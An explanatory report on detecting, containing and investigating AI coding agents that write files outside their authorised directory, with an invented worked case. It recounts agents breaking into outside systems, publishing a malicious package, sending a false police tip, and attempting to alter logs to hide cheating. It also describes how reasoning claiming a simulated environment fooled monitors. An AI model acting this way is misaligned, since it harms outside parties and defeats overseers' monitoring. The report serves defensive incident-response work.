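# Responding when an AI agent writes files outside its working directory

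## How a working directory becomes a boundary, and what counts as leaving it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes its task or someone stops it. Programmers use agents to repair code, run tests and install software, which involves creating and changing files. Developers usually point an agent to one folder, its working directory, and expect the changes to stay there. Sometimes an agent changes files elsewhere. It may overwrite a neighbouring project's files or alter a script that runs the next time somebody opens a terminal. How developers should respond falls under incident response, the branch of computer security that deals with finding, stopping and repairing harm. Most of it applies to agents, but some of it needs rethinking when a model changed the files.

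*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides an agent's loop into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. A tool is an action that the harness, the software around the model, offers the model, such as running a shell command, editing a file or fetching a web page. The model produces only text, so it uses a tool by emitting a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model. An agent can therefore change a file in two ways. The harness may write the file itself, through a built-in editing tool, or it may start another program, such as a test runner or a package manager, that writes files.

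Every running program has a current directory, which the operating system uses to complete relative file paths. If an agent's shell starts in /work/app and writes to tests/login.py, the file lands at /work/app/tests/login.py. If the shell writes to the full path /work/billing/config.py, the file lands there, wherever the shell started. The current directory doesn't determine where the agent is allowed to write. That depends on the user account, and coding agents commonly run with the same permissions as the person who launched them. The working directory therefore becomes a boundary only when something blocks writes outside it.

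### Four layers that can enforce the limit

The simplest limit is a sentence in the model's instructions telling it to change only files under /work/app. Only the model's compliance enforces this, so if the model ignores the sentence or loses track of it in a long run, the write goes through. According to *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, the security company CrowdStrike puts its full policy into every agent's instructions, but only to save the agent from wasting turns on actions that other controls would block. Dehghantanha gives the general reason for this caution, which is that from a security point of view the model is an untrusted code generator, and developers should validate its output before anything executes it.

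A path check in the harness does some of that validation. Before the harness carries out a tool call, it works out which file the call would touch and compares the location with a list. If a model disregards its instructions and tries to write to /work/billing with the editing tool, the harness refuses the call or holds it until a person decides. Shell commands are harder to check because the harness has only the command's text, and a command that starts a test suite shows little about what the tests will write. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once a separate program is running, the harness can neither see nor control what it does. CrowdStrike checks every shell command before it runs, but concedes that the check matches known patterns, which a novel command could evade. Human approval doesn't solve the problem,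 since the approver reads the same text, and NVIDIA warns that people who approve commands all day stop reading them.

Operating-system rules apply to the running program instead. When the harness starts a command, it can attach a list of places where the process may write. Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, and the kernel blocks writes to any place not on the list. On macOS the mechanism is Seatbelt; on Linux both Anthropic and OpenAI use a tool called bubblewrap. Any program that the command starts inherits the rules, so a test that tries to write to a forbidden folder fails with an error, whatever the model chose to run. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that, unlike permission checks, the operating system's limit holds even if an allowed command "does more than its name suggests".

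These rules apply only to processes that run under them, and which processes do so varies by product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands. According to Anthropic, the file-editing tools follow permission rules in the harness instead, and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) run with the user's full access. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a limit that applies to both built-in file operations and the commands the agent starts. A developer who assumes that an enabled sandbox covers every write may be wrong about where the boundary is.

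A container or a virtual machine can enclose the whole agent, including its harness. In a container, the host's own kernel gives a group of processes a separate view of the file system. A virtual machine runs a second kernel on top of a hypervisor, the software that divides up the physical machine. If the model ignores its instructions, the write may well succeed, but it happens inside the enclosure and does not change the host's files. To reach the host from a container, a program must exploit a flaw in the kernel they share, which the University of Cambridge notes has happened in practice. To escape a virtual machine, it must first defeat separation that the hardware enforces.

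The weak point for stray file writes is the folders that developers share with the enclosure. They have to share some so the agent can work on their code, and the agent can change anything shared as writable. Docker's *Isolation layers* therefore counts the workspace as a layer separate from the hypervisor. A virtual machine that shares all of /work as writable protects the rest of the host but not /work/billing.

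### What the agent can write, what it may write, and what counts as an escape

The writable area, where the sandbox lets the agent write, often differs from the working directory. In Codex, it includes the current directory and temporary directories such as /tmp, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but some folders inside it are read-only, including .git, which holds version-control data. In Claude Code, if the working directory is a second checkout of a repository, the agent can also write to most of the main repository's shared .git folder.

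Settings can also change the boundary. Claude Code merges the lists of writable paths from every level of configuration, so one developer's local entry adds to the organisation's list. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains that in Codex, an older sandbox setting in any active configuration layer replaces the newer permission profile. A team can therefore read its own policy and still be wrong about the current limit. Codex's /status command shows which directories the workspace contains, and running it is safer than inferring them from a settings file.

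The writable area is everywhere the sandbox lets the agent write. The authorised area consists of the places where the developers have agreed that this agent may write for this task, plus any that a person entitled to do so approves during the run. An escape is any write outside the authorised area, regardless of whether the sandbox allowed it or why the agent made it.

This report defines escape by authorisation rather than intent because investigators can compare a file's location with a policy in seconds, whereas they learn about intent late, if at all. CrowdStrike also defines escape by authorisation, whether the behaviour comes from the model, from hostile text the agent has read or from a defect in the harness, though its term includes data theft and runaway spending as well. This report's definition covers some routine events, such as a package manager filling its usual cache when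 nobody authorised the cache. That seems tolerable, since how serious an escape is remains a separate judgement. The definition also requires a written policy, because a team whose only policy is its sandbox configuration has nothing to check that configuration against.

Escapes come about in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

- The harness computed the limit wrongly. The developers asked for one folder and the software derived a different writable area, as in a since-repaired flaw in Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex.
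- The limit was absent or misconfigured. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for instance because a required package is missing, the default is to show a warning and run commands without it. Administrators can change a setting so that the program refuses to start instead.
- The agent worked around a limit that was correct and in force, for example by reaching a file through a tool that the limit did not cover. On networks, the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during an evaluation is a far larger case of agents getting past their limits.
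- A permitted file later took effect outside. The agent wrote inside the authorised area, and another process with wider permissions afterwards ran or read the file.

An agent can work around a limit without planning to evade control. A model that hits an error tries another way, which is much of what makes agents useful. Claude Code officially supports this: when a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may retry it outside the sandbox, but the user has to approve the retry. A write approved this way is authorised, so it doesn't count as an escape.

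Files that take effect later are the hardest to spot in a record of writes, because the agent's write breaks no location rule and a second process makes the write that escapes the directory. NVIDIA's example is a hook configuration inside a repository, which can affect everyone who copies the repository, and hooks often run outside any sandbox. NVIDIA therefore wants the agent blocked from writing to agent configuration files, even within its workspace, with no way for a user to approve an exception through the tool. Codex partly does this by making some folders read-only.

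### The stages of a response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a common vocabulary for incident response in the third revision of its Special Publication 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The publication groups the work into six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting policy and responsibilities, understanding the risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself.

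Detection covers monitoring and analysis, up to the point where someone declares an incident. Response includes working out what happened and why, informing those concerned, containment and eradication. Containment keeps the incident from spreading, and eradication removes what it left behind, such as a planted file or a compromised account. In recovery, staff restore systems from checked copies and confirm that everything works normally. The 2012 edition drew these activities as a circle, with the lessons at the end. Nelson and colleagues want lessons passed on as soon as anyone learns them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months.

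The publication defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An incident is an occurrence that jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. An agent that leaves its authorised area fits the policy clause, without proof of damage or intent, provided that the area is part of the security policy. The fit is imperfect because all seven of the publication's examples of incidents involve an attacker. The publication also leaves out practical procedures because these change too often and vary too much between technologies, so agent developers get an order of work from it but have to fill in the steps themselves.

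Some of the assumptions behind that order don't hold when the actor is a model. Responders are used to replaying a failure, where the same input gives the same bad output, and confirming a patch by checking that the output changes. Microsoft points out that a model may give a different result for the same prompt tomorrow, and that the cause may lie in how training, context and input combined, so one clean rerun proves little. The model may also still be working when the alert arrives, which strengthens the case for Microsoft's advice to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. But an agent can leave evidence that a human intruder seldom does, in a transcript that records the instructions, the actions, their results and, where the developers kept it, the model's reasoning before each action. Nelson and colleagues adopt a definition of evidence as "grounds for belief or disbelief",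 and investigators should treat reasoning text that way, weighing it against the actions rather than accepting it as true. They also need access to these records. OpenAI preserves agent logs from its own use of Codex for audits, but Codex doesn't export such records to a monitoring system unless someone turns that on.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a team asks an agent to fix failing tests in /work/app. The team's policy allows the agent to write in that folder and in /tmp. Over 40 minutes, the agent writes 212 files, 14 of them outside /work/app.

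| Location | Files | Writable | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| /work/app, the working directory | 198 | yes | yes |
| A package cache in /work, shared with other agents | 9 | yes | no |
| /work/billing | 3 | yes | no |
| A start-up script in /work that other shells run | 1 | yes | no |
| /tmp | 1 | yes | yes |

Thirteen of the 14 writes are escapes. The file in /tmp is not, although it lies outside the working directory. The harness had made all of /work writable, so the sandbox had no rule against any of the 13, and the agent did not have to bypass anything. Either the harness computed the limit wrongly or somebody configured it too broadly, and the files' locations don't show which. Writing to the start-up script broke the policy, and the script also needs watching because its contents take effect again each time another shell runs it, with that shell's permissions, even after the agent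 has stopped.

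## Records and monitors that reveal a write outside the boundary

Nothing blocked the 13 escapes in the invented case, so no error message alerted the team. The team will learn of them only if something was already recording the agent's writes or if somebody comes across the changed files. Investigators will also need those records to find the cause, and they can't recover them afterwards if nobody kept them.

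### What to record before anything goes wrong

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, trace incidents to how developers built the system, the circumstances of the run, and the agent's errors in understanding its situation or choosing its actions. Testing each possible cause requires specific evidence, so they ask developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. For stray file writes, the evidence needed consists of five records.

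The transcript shows the agent's instructions and its tool calls. It should hold both the full output of every command and the part that the harness (the software around the model) passed back to the model, because the two can differ. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the harness doesn't show the model every error message. An investigator with only the full output might conclude that the model had ignored a warning that it never received.

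The harness version and settings matter because the harness computes the limit, and an update can change how it is computed. Some products merge several levels of configuration, so the team should save the merged result rather than one settings file.

A separate record should show where the agent could actually write. With bubblewrap on Linux, the harness can get this from the sandbox's list of mounted folders, which marks each one as writable or read-only. It can then confirm the list by trying to create a file in a few forbidden places. In the invented case, a script could have compared this record with the policy and detected the mismatch before the agent wrote anything.

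Process and file events from the operating system show which programs started which others, and which files each one created, changed, renamed or deleted. They fill in details that the transcript leaves out. For example, a test suite that writes 50 files appears in the transcript as a single command.

The harness's records and the operating system's events need a shared identifier for each run. The harness can number its runs, but the operating system's events include only process numbers, which the system reuses. On Linux, the harness can start each run in its own control group, which child processes inherit, and record which group belongs to which run. If each tool call also has a number and a time, an investigator can trace a changed file back to the process that wrote it, the command that started the process and the model's reasoning just before the command.

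The volume of write records is manageable. The run in the invented case produced 212 writes. At 500 bytes per record, 100,000 such runs a day would generate about 11 gigabytes, although process events would add to that.

### Why the agent must not be able to write to its own logs

Coding agents often run with the permissions of the person who runs them and commonly save transcripts in that person's home directory. An agent that clears old logs to free disk space could therefore delete the record of its own run without meaning to hide anything.

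An agent might also do so deliberately, though there is little evidence of this so far. Anthropic examined four incidents from 2026 in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and found no attempt to conceal what they had done. But agents have gained enough access to tamper with logs. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), a case study of that year's incidents, recounts that OpenAI's agents obtained root access, or full administrative control, on the virtual machine that hosted a testing sandbox. From that point, nobody could have relied on logs stored only on that machine.

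The recorder should run outside the sandbox and immediately send each record to another machine. The receiving service should accept new records but allow no changes to old ones, and the agent's processes should have no access to the service's credentials.

Numbering the records makes gaps visible, and chaining them with hashes makes alterations visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. With each record *rᵢ*, the recorder stores *hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)*, where *H* is the hash function. Changing record 50 changes *h₅₀* and every hash after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the chain, so the team should keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else.

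Transcripts often contain passwords and customer data, which is a good reason to limit who can read them, but teams may also be tempted to delete them early. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents about seven months after it happened, when a team that deleted transcripts after 90 days would no longer have had the transcript to search.

### Detection methods and their blind spots

The easiest signal to collect is a write that the sandbox refused. On macOS, the kernel can report Seatbelt violations to the system log. Bubblewrap doesn't log refusals, because it only makes folders read-only and the kernel returns the error, so a Linux team needs a separate rule to record failed attempts. Many refusals are innocent, since ordinary programs routinely try to save settings in the home directory, but a series of them in one run deserves more attention. When Anthropic replayed parts of one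 incident with a blocking monitor switched on, Claude Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Records of refusals can't reveal a write that the sandbox allowed, so they miss writes that get through because the sandbox's limit was set incorrectly.

Operating-system file events cover successful writes. Linux has three common sources of them:

- The audit system adds a log entry whenever a program makes a request to the kernel that matches a rule, such as opening a file under /work for writing. The entry identifies the program, the user and the path.
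- The fanotify interface notifies a listening program of changes across a whole mounted file system.
- Tools based on eBPF load small programs into the kernel, where they run at chosen points, such as the opening of a file. They can discard uninteresting events before passing on the rest.

On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework supplies similar events to monitoring programs that Apple has authorised. Whatever the source, a checker then compares each path with the authorised area. It has to use the file's real location, because a symbolic link (a file that points to another file or directory) inside /work/app can lead to /work/billing. It also has to cover renames and deletions as well as edits, since all three can change files outside the directory.

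Recording events slows the machine somewhat, and installing one package can touch thousands of files. A recorder that falls behind may drop events, so it should count the ones it loses. An audit rule on opening files shows that a program could have written to a file, but not what it wrote. Fanotify doesn't report changes made through memory mapping, which lets a program edit a file as if it were ordinary memory.

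A recorder on the host can follow programs inside a container, because they use the host's kernel, but not programs inside a virtual machine. When a program in a virtual machine writes to a shared folder, the recorder logs only the file-sharing service making the write. It also misses anything the agent changes on another computer. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended system changes and left the machine unusable. Only a recorder on that machine would have captured those changes.

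Instead of using a recorder, a team can compare files before and after the run. A script lists every file in the chosen folders with its size, permissions and hash, then lists them again when the agent finishes and reports the differences. This works on any operating system. Reading every file twice takes most of the time, but file systems that support snapshots can list the changes faster. The comparison shows what changed but not which program changed it, which is a serious weakness in folders that several agents share. It also misses any file that a program created and deleted during the run. Because it finds changes only after the run, other shells in the invented case could have executed the altered start-up script for 40 minutes before anyone compared the files.

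A model can read the transcript after the run, or read it live and judge each action before the harness carries it out. Unlike a path check, it can consider context, such as whether the user's request implied a change elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests. The developers pay for a model call on every action or transcript, and a live monitor delays the agent. The monitor can judge only what the transcript contains, which may not include a file that an installer wrote in the background.

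The agent's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested its after-the-fact monitor on three of its four incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed a break-in by an internal research model if the model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. A team can run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate the agent's run if either version raises an alert, though this will produce more false alarms.

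Live monitoring gave similarly uneven results. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier model allows or blocks proposed actions before they run. According to Anthropic, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those by an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions permitted. All three incidents were network attacks that lasted for hours. A single edit to a neighbouring project's configuration looks much more ordinary, so these rates are probably a poor guide to how often a monitor would catch one.

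Finally, people may report a problem. Reports cost the developers nothing and can reveal failures that no monitor was designed to detect, but they depend on somebody noticing the problem. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company initially reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the activity. A colleague whose files have changed may blame a recent update or another colleague. Reports are more likely if the team publishes an address for them and marks the files its agents change.

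To compare the methods on the invented case, suppose the agent edited the three billing files with the harness's editing tool. It also ran one install command, which filled the package cache and changed the start-up script. The test runner created the file in /tmp and deleted it when the tests ended.

| Method | Package cache (9 files) | /work/billing (3) | Start-up script (1) | /tmp (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
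| Log of refused writes | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| File events checked against the policy | all 9 | all 3 | caught | recorded, correctly no alert |
| Comparison of files before and after | changes found, but other agents write here too | all 3 | caught, after the run | missed, already deleted |
| Model reading the transcript | sees only the install command | probably all 3 | sees only the install command | probably missed |
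| Reports from people | unlikely | likely if billing breaks | possible if a shell misbehaves | none |

Only the file events show all 13 writes outside the boundary and link them to the run. The team in the example collects these events and checks them against its policy once an hour. One check happens to fall 40 minutes into the run, so the alert arrives while the agent is still working.

### The false-alarm problem

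Escapes are rare, so even a monitor that looks accurate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company runs agents 100,000 times a day, and 10 of those runs contain an escape. If a model that reads every transcript catches 95% of the escapes and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts a day and 9 or 10 correct ones.

- True alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
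- Share of alerts that are true: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 ≈ 0.94%

Reviewers would read about 106 alerts for each escape they found. At five minutes per alert, that is 84 hours of work a day, enough to occupy ten full-time staff. Catching every escape would raise the share of alerts that are real escapes to only 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless run in 10,500.

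Reading fewer transcripts saves money but catches proportionally fewer escapes. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, before its incidents, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. If the company in this example read one transcript in 20, it would catch an escape roughly every two days and miss about 19 others in that time.

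An alert also does little good if the person who receives it dismisses it. When Anthropic vetted training environments, faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them, and human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. According to Raftari, OpenAI's monitoring detected port scanning on 27 June 2026, before its agents reached Hugging Face, but the evaluation continued.

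The calculation depends heavily on the base rate, the share of runs that contain an escape. Laboratory tests are a poor source for that rate. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Siren, a test in which Anthropic gave six models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes where helpful but forbidden resources were within reach. Claude Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios, while the newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. If 1.6% of ordinary runs contained an escape, about 61% of the example monitor's alerts would be true. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models, and Exame cautions that the rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. A team has to measure its own base rate, for instance by checking the file events from a random sample of runs.

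Running an exact check on file paths first reduces the number of runs the model has to read. The check compares text to determine whether a path lies inside the authorised area, so it takes very little compute and has no error rate in the statistical sense. With complete file events and an up-to-date policy, it would pick out exactly the 10 runs with an escape. Real policies lag behind, for example when a user approves a new folder during a run and the list doesn't include it yet. Suppose the check picks out 200 runs, including all 10 with an escape, and the model reads only those 200.

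| | Model alone | Path check, then model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts the model reads | 100,000 | 200 |
| True alerts | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | 1.9 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.94% | 83% |

The last column assumes that the model still wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. That is optimistic, because the 190 remaining harmless runs are unusual. If it flagged 10% of them, a third of the alerts would be true, still about 35 times the earlier share.

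There is a case for having the model rank the cases at this stage rather than discard any. It misses 5% of escapes, so every other day it would discard a real one that the path check had already found. Two or three people could read all 200 cases in a day at five minutes each, starting with the ones the model ranks as most worrying.

The path check can't find writes that the recorder missed. It also passes changes to permitted files inside the working directory, such as hooks and build scripts, that can later take effect outside it. To catch these changes, the team can keep a short list of such files and also send the model any run that changes one of them.

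### Searching old runs

Once a team has found one escape, it needs to know whether there were earlier ones. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed 141,006 runs and, by the following day, had identified three incidents across six runs.

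All three took place in environments supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
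- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or less before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

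In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. The July search had missed it because the search left out a set of transcripts of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet therefore did not include every run with access.

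Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. As in the path check above, it ran the test that needed less compute first, scanning for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

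Raftari argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can demonstrate complete transcripts, intact logs, a sufficiently sensitive search and independent validation. As a rough calculation, suppose a search covers a share *c* of all runs and finds a share *s* of the escapes in them. If the expected number of escapes is *N*, the probability of finding none is *e*^(−*Ncs*), which falls to 5% when *Ncs* is about 3. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only expected numbers above about 3/(*cs*). That limit is just over three escapes with complete coverage and a 95% detection rate, but 12 if the search covers half of the runs and finds half of the escapes in them.

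Even this assumes that the omitted runs resemble the others, which is doubtful when they were left out for a particular reason, such as a mistaken belief that they had no internet access.

Anthropic's second search greatly improved coverage, but its sensitivity is harder to judge. Finding four known incidents again is a weak test, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four one time in 20. A team can test its search more thoroughly by planting artificial escapes in copies of old records. If the search finds all 60 planted cases, its detection rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence, provided that the planted cases resemble real ones.

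A clean result also applies only to the kind of event that was searched for. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases that the company considers much less severe, including one in which Claude ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review that began in July had by then expanded from sealed security evaluations to web-search tests, internal use and training environments.

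In one of the new cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip doesn't contradict the September result, which concerned only incidents at least as severe as the first four and so didn't rule out less severe ones.

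Old file writes are harder to find than old network connections if the team kept only transcripts. In its first scan, Anthropic could search the text for network addresses. In the invented case, a similar search for paths outside /work/app would find the three billing edits but miss the other ten escapes, because the transcript shows only the install command that caused them. A team that stored file events and the policy that applied to each run can run the exact path check over its whole history. Without file events, it can compare old backups of the neighbouring folders, but if several agents were working at once, the backups won't show which one made a change.

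## Judging severity, stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

In the invented case, the alert reaches an on-call engineer 40 minutes into the run and lists 14 files outside /work/app. She doesn't yet know why the agent wrote them, but she doesn't need to before she acts. She can answer most of the important questions from the file paths, the policy and a list of running processes.

- Was the location permitted? If the file is inside the authorised area, the engineer can usually close the alert, unless it is something like a hook that takes effect elsewhere.
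- Is the agent still running? This doesn't change the harm already done, but it determines how fast she has to act. So far the agent has made 13 escapes in 40 minutes, or about one every three minutes.
- Will anything execute or read the file? A stray text file in an unused folder can wait until morning. A start-up script or a service's configuration can't, because another program will act on its contents, often with wider permissions than the agent had.
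- Can the team undo the write? Version control makes an overwritten file easy to restore, while a file with no backup may be gone. Restoring a file also doesn't reverse what another program did after reading it.
- Do other agents use the location? If they do, one bad write can affect many runs, and agents may act on text that earlier ones left behind.
- Did the agent note that it was out of bounds? If its reasoning mentions that a folder lies outside the task and it writes there anyway, it will probably try again, so the incident is more serious. Silence shouldn't count in the agent's favour, since Anthropic's models attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated.

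### A severity scale

The answers translate into four levels.

| Level | When it applies | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no incident | The location is authorised and nothing outside the run will act on the file | Close the alert and keep the record |
| 1, minor | The location is unauthorised, but the write can't affect anyone else and the team can undo it | Suspend the agent and review the run the same day |
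| 2, serious | The write could affect other people, services or agents, or the team can't undo it | Suspend the agent, block writes to the location and tell its owner within the hour |
| 3, critical | Another program will run the file automatically outside the agent's sandbox, or the agent can change its own limits or logs | Take the level 2 steps immediately, call in the security team and suspend every agent that shares the location |

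Each file gets the highest level that any answer supports, and the run gets the level of its worst file. Averaging would hide one dangerous script among 198 ordinary edits. If the engineer doesn't know an answer, she assumes the worse one until somebody checks. Evidence that the agent knew it was out of bounds raises the level by one, but she shouldn't wait until she has read the whole transcript to act on the other answers.

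| Files in the invented case | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| /tmp (1) | 0 | The policy allows it |
| /work/billing (3) | 2 | They belong to another project, and a running service may read them |
| Package cache (9) | 2 for now | Other agents may install software from it |
| Start-up script (1) | 3 | Every new shell that uses it will run it, with that shell's permissions |

The cache files could drop to level 1 once someone confirms that their hashes match the package registry's published hashes. The start-up script is the most urgent of the 13 escapes.

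Teams can draw these lines differently, and one whose agents handle customer data might make level 3 broader. Drawing them before the first alert matters more than exactly where they fall. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), advisers at the security research firm IANS recommend clear thresholds for when odd agent behaviour becomes an incident, with predefined steps to isolate the agent and an investigation before anyone restores its access.

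### Containing the agent

The steps below start with the agent and work outwards, so that later steps catch what earlier ones missed. This order suits file writes, but if an agent is sending data out, the team should cut the network first.

1. Suspend the agent and every process it started. If the run has its own control group, one command freezes everything in it. The part of the harness that talks to the model has to stop as well. If the engineer stops only the current shell command, the harness returns an error to the model, which will probably try another way.
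2. Stop scheduled and background jobs. The control group doesn't contain processes that another service started on the agent's behalf, such as a timed job or a container launched through Docker. The engineer looks through the job scheduler, the container list and the build system for anything created since the run began.
3. Make shared locations read-only. Other agents may be running with the same faulty limit, and correcting the settings file won't help, because a running sandbox generally keeps the limits it started with. An administrator can make the underlying file system read-only or suspend the other agents too.
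4. Revoke the credentials the agent could reach, even if nothing shows that it used them. These include passwords and access keys in its environment variables and in the home directory. The team has to revoke them at the service that accepts them, since deleting the local file leaves any copies valid.
5. Cut the machine's network at a firewall or the hypervisor. A process that the first two steps missed could reverse a change made on the machine itself, but it would have a much harder time reversing one made outside it.
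6. Quarantine the files before another program runs them. The team moves them to storage that no agent can read, and records their original location, times and permissions. Taking away a start-up script's execute permission doesn't disable it, because a shell only needs to read the script.

This order has to change in the invented case because somebody could open a terminal at any moment and run the altered start-up script, whether or not the agent has stopped. So while the engineer freezes the run, a colleague moves the script into quarantine and puts an empty file in its place. They finish at minute 42. The agent happened to be reading files during those two minutes, so the total stays at 212 writes. Any shell that ran the script earlier still needs checking.

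Making /work read-only will also interrupt uninvolved colleagues and agents. That disruption is justified at level 3, but at level 1 it is usually enough to suspend the one agent.

### Suspending, killing and taking a snapshot

Suspending a process stops it from running but keeps it in memory, whereas killing it ends it permanently. Suspending is the better default because it preserves evidence and loses much less time on false alarms. The evidence includes text the harness hasn't yet saved and deleted files that a process still holds open, which Linux keeps on disk only until the process closes them. In the earlier monitoring example, the path check flagged 200 runs a day, of which 190 were harmless. Suspending each harmless run for ten minutes would lose about 32 hours of agent time in total. Killing them would lose about 127 hours if each had to repeat 40 minutes of work.

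Suspending the agent has drawbacks. A suspended process keeps its file locks, which can block other programs. Its network connections time out, so the run may not resume properly, and a colleague or an automatic script may resume it by mistake. If the agent has administrator rights, one of its processes may have left the control group and could unfreeze the rest. In that case, the team should pause the whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. If there is no virtual machine, killing the processes and disconnecting the machine is safer than relying on the freeze.

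When the team does kill a process, a forced kill prevents the program from cleaning up as it could after a normal termination request, which often means deleting its temporary files. The contents of memory disappear either way.

Suspending the agent before taking a snapshot gives the team nearly the same evidence as taking the snapshot first, without the extra writes. Copying 16 gigabytes of memory at 500 megabytes a second takes 32 seconds, during which the agent in the example would write about three more files on average. The average understates the risk, since a single install command wrote all nine cache files. Some responders still prefer to take the snapshot first. With human intruders, there is an argument for watching quietly for a while, because a clumsy first move warns the intruder before anyone has found every way back in. That argument is weaker for an agent that is still writing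 files. A snapshot should come first only if the team cannot suspend the agent and can tolerate whatever it does in the meantime.

### What to copy

Once the run is frozen, the team should copy the evidence that will disappear soonest and only then begin repairs.

- Memory of the frozen processes, along with the list of processes, open files and network connections. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this memory contains the harness and the conversation but not the model's internal state, so the team should also ask the provider to keep its records of the requests.
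- Temporary files, and scheduled jobs created during the run.
- Every changed file, with its times, owner and permissions, and the latest version from before the run. A read-only snapshot of the disk is best, because opening files to inspect them can change their recorded access times.
- The complete, unedited transcript, including the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions).
- The model's exact version and sampling settings, which control the randomness in its output, together with the harness, sandbox and policy records from the start of the run. Without these, nobody can replay the run from the same starting point.
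- File events, refused writes and alerts from outside the sandbox.
- A log of the response itself, showing who learned what, when they learned it and what they decided.

The team should keep both the full transcript and any summaries the harness made of it. Many harnesses shorten a long conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary (compaction), so late in a run the model may have had only a summary of an instruction that appears in full in the log. While investigating the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs, partly by abusing compaction, to hide cheating from automatic graders. It observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors used. If the team has to remove passwords from a transcript, it should do so in a copy and leave the original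 unchanged.

The team then records a hash of each copy and stores everything where agents can't reach it, which also keeps later agents from using what an earlier one left behind.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

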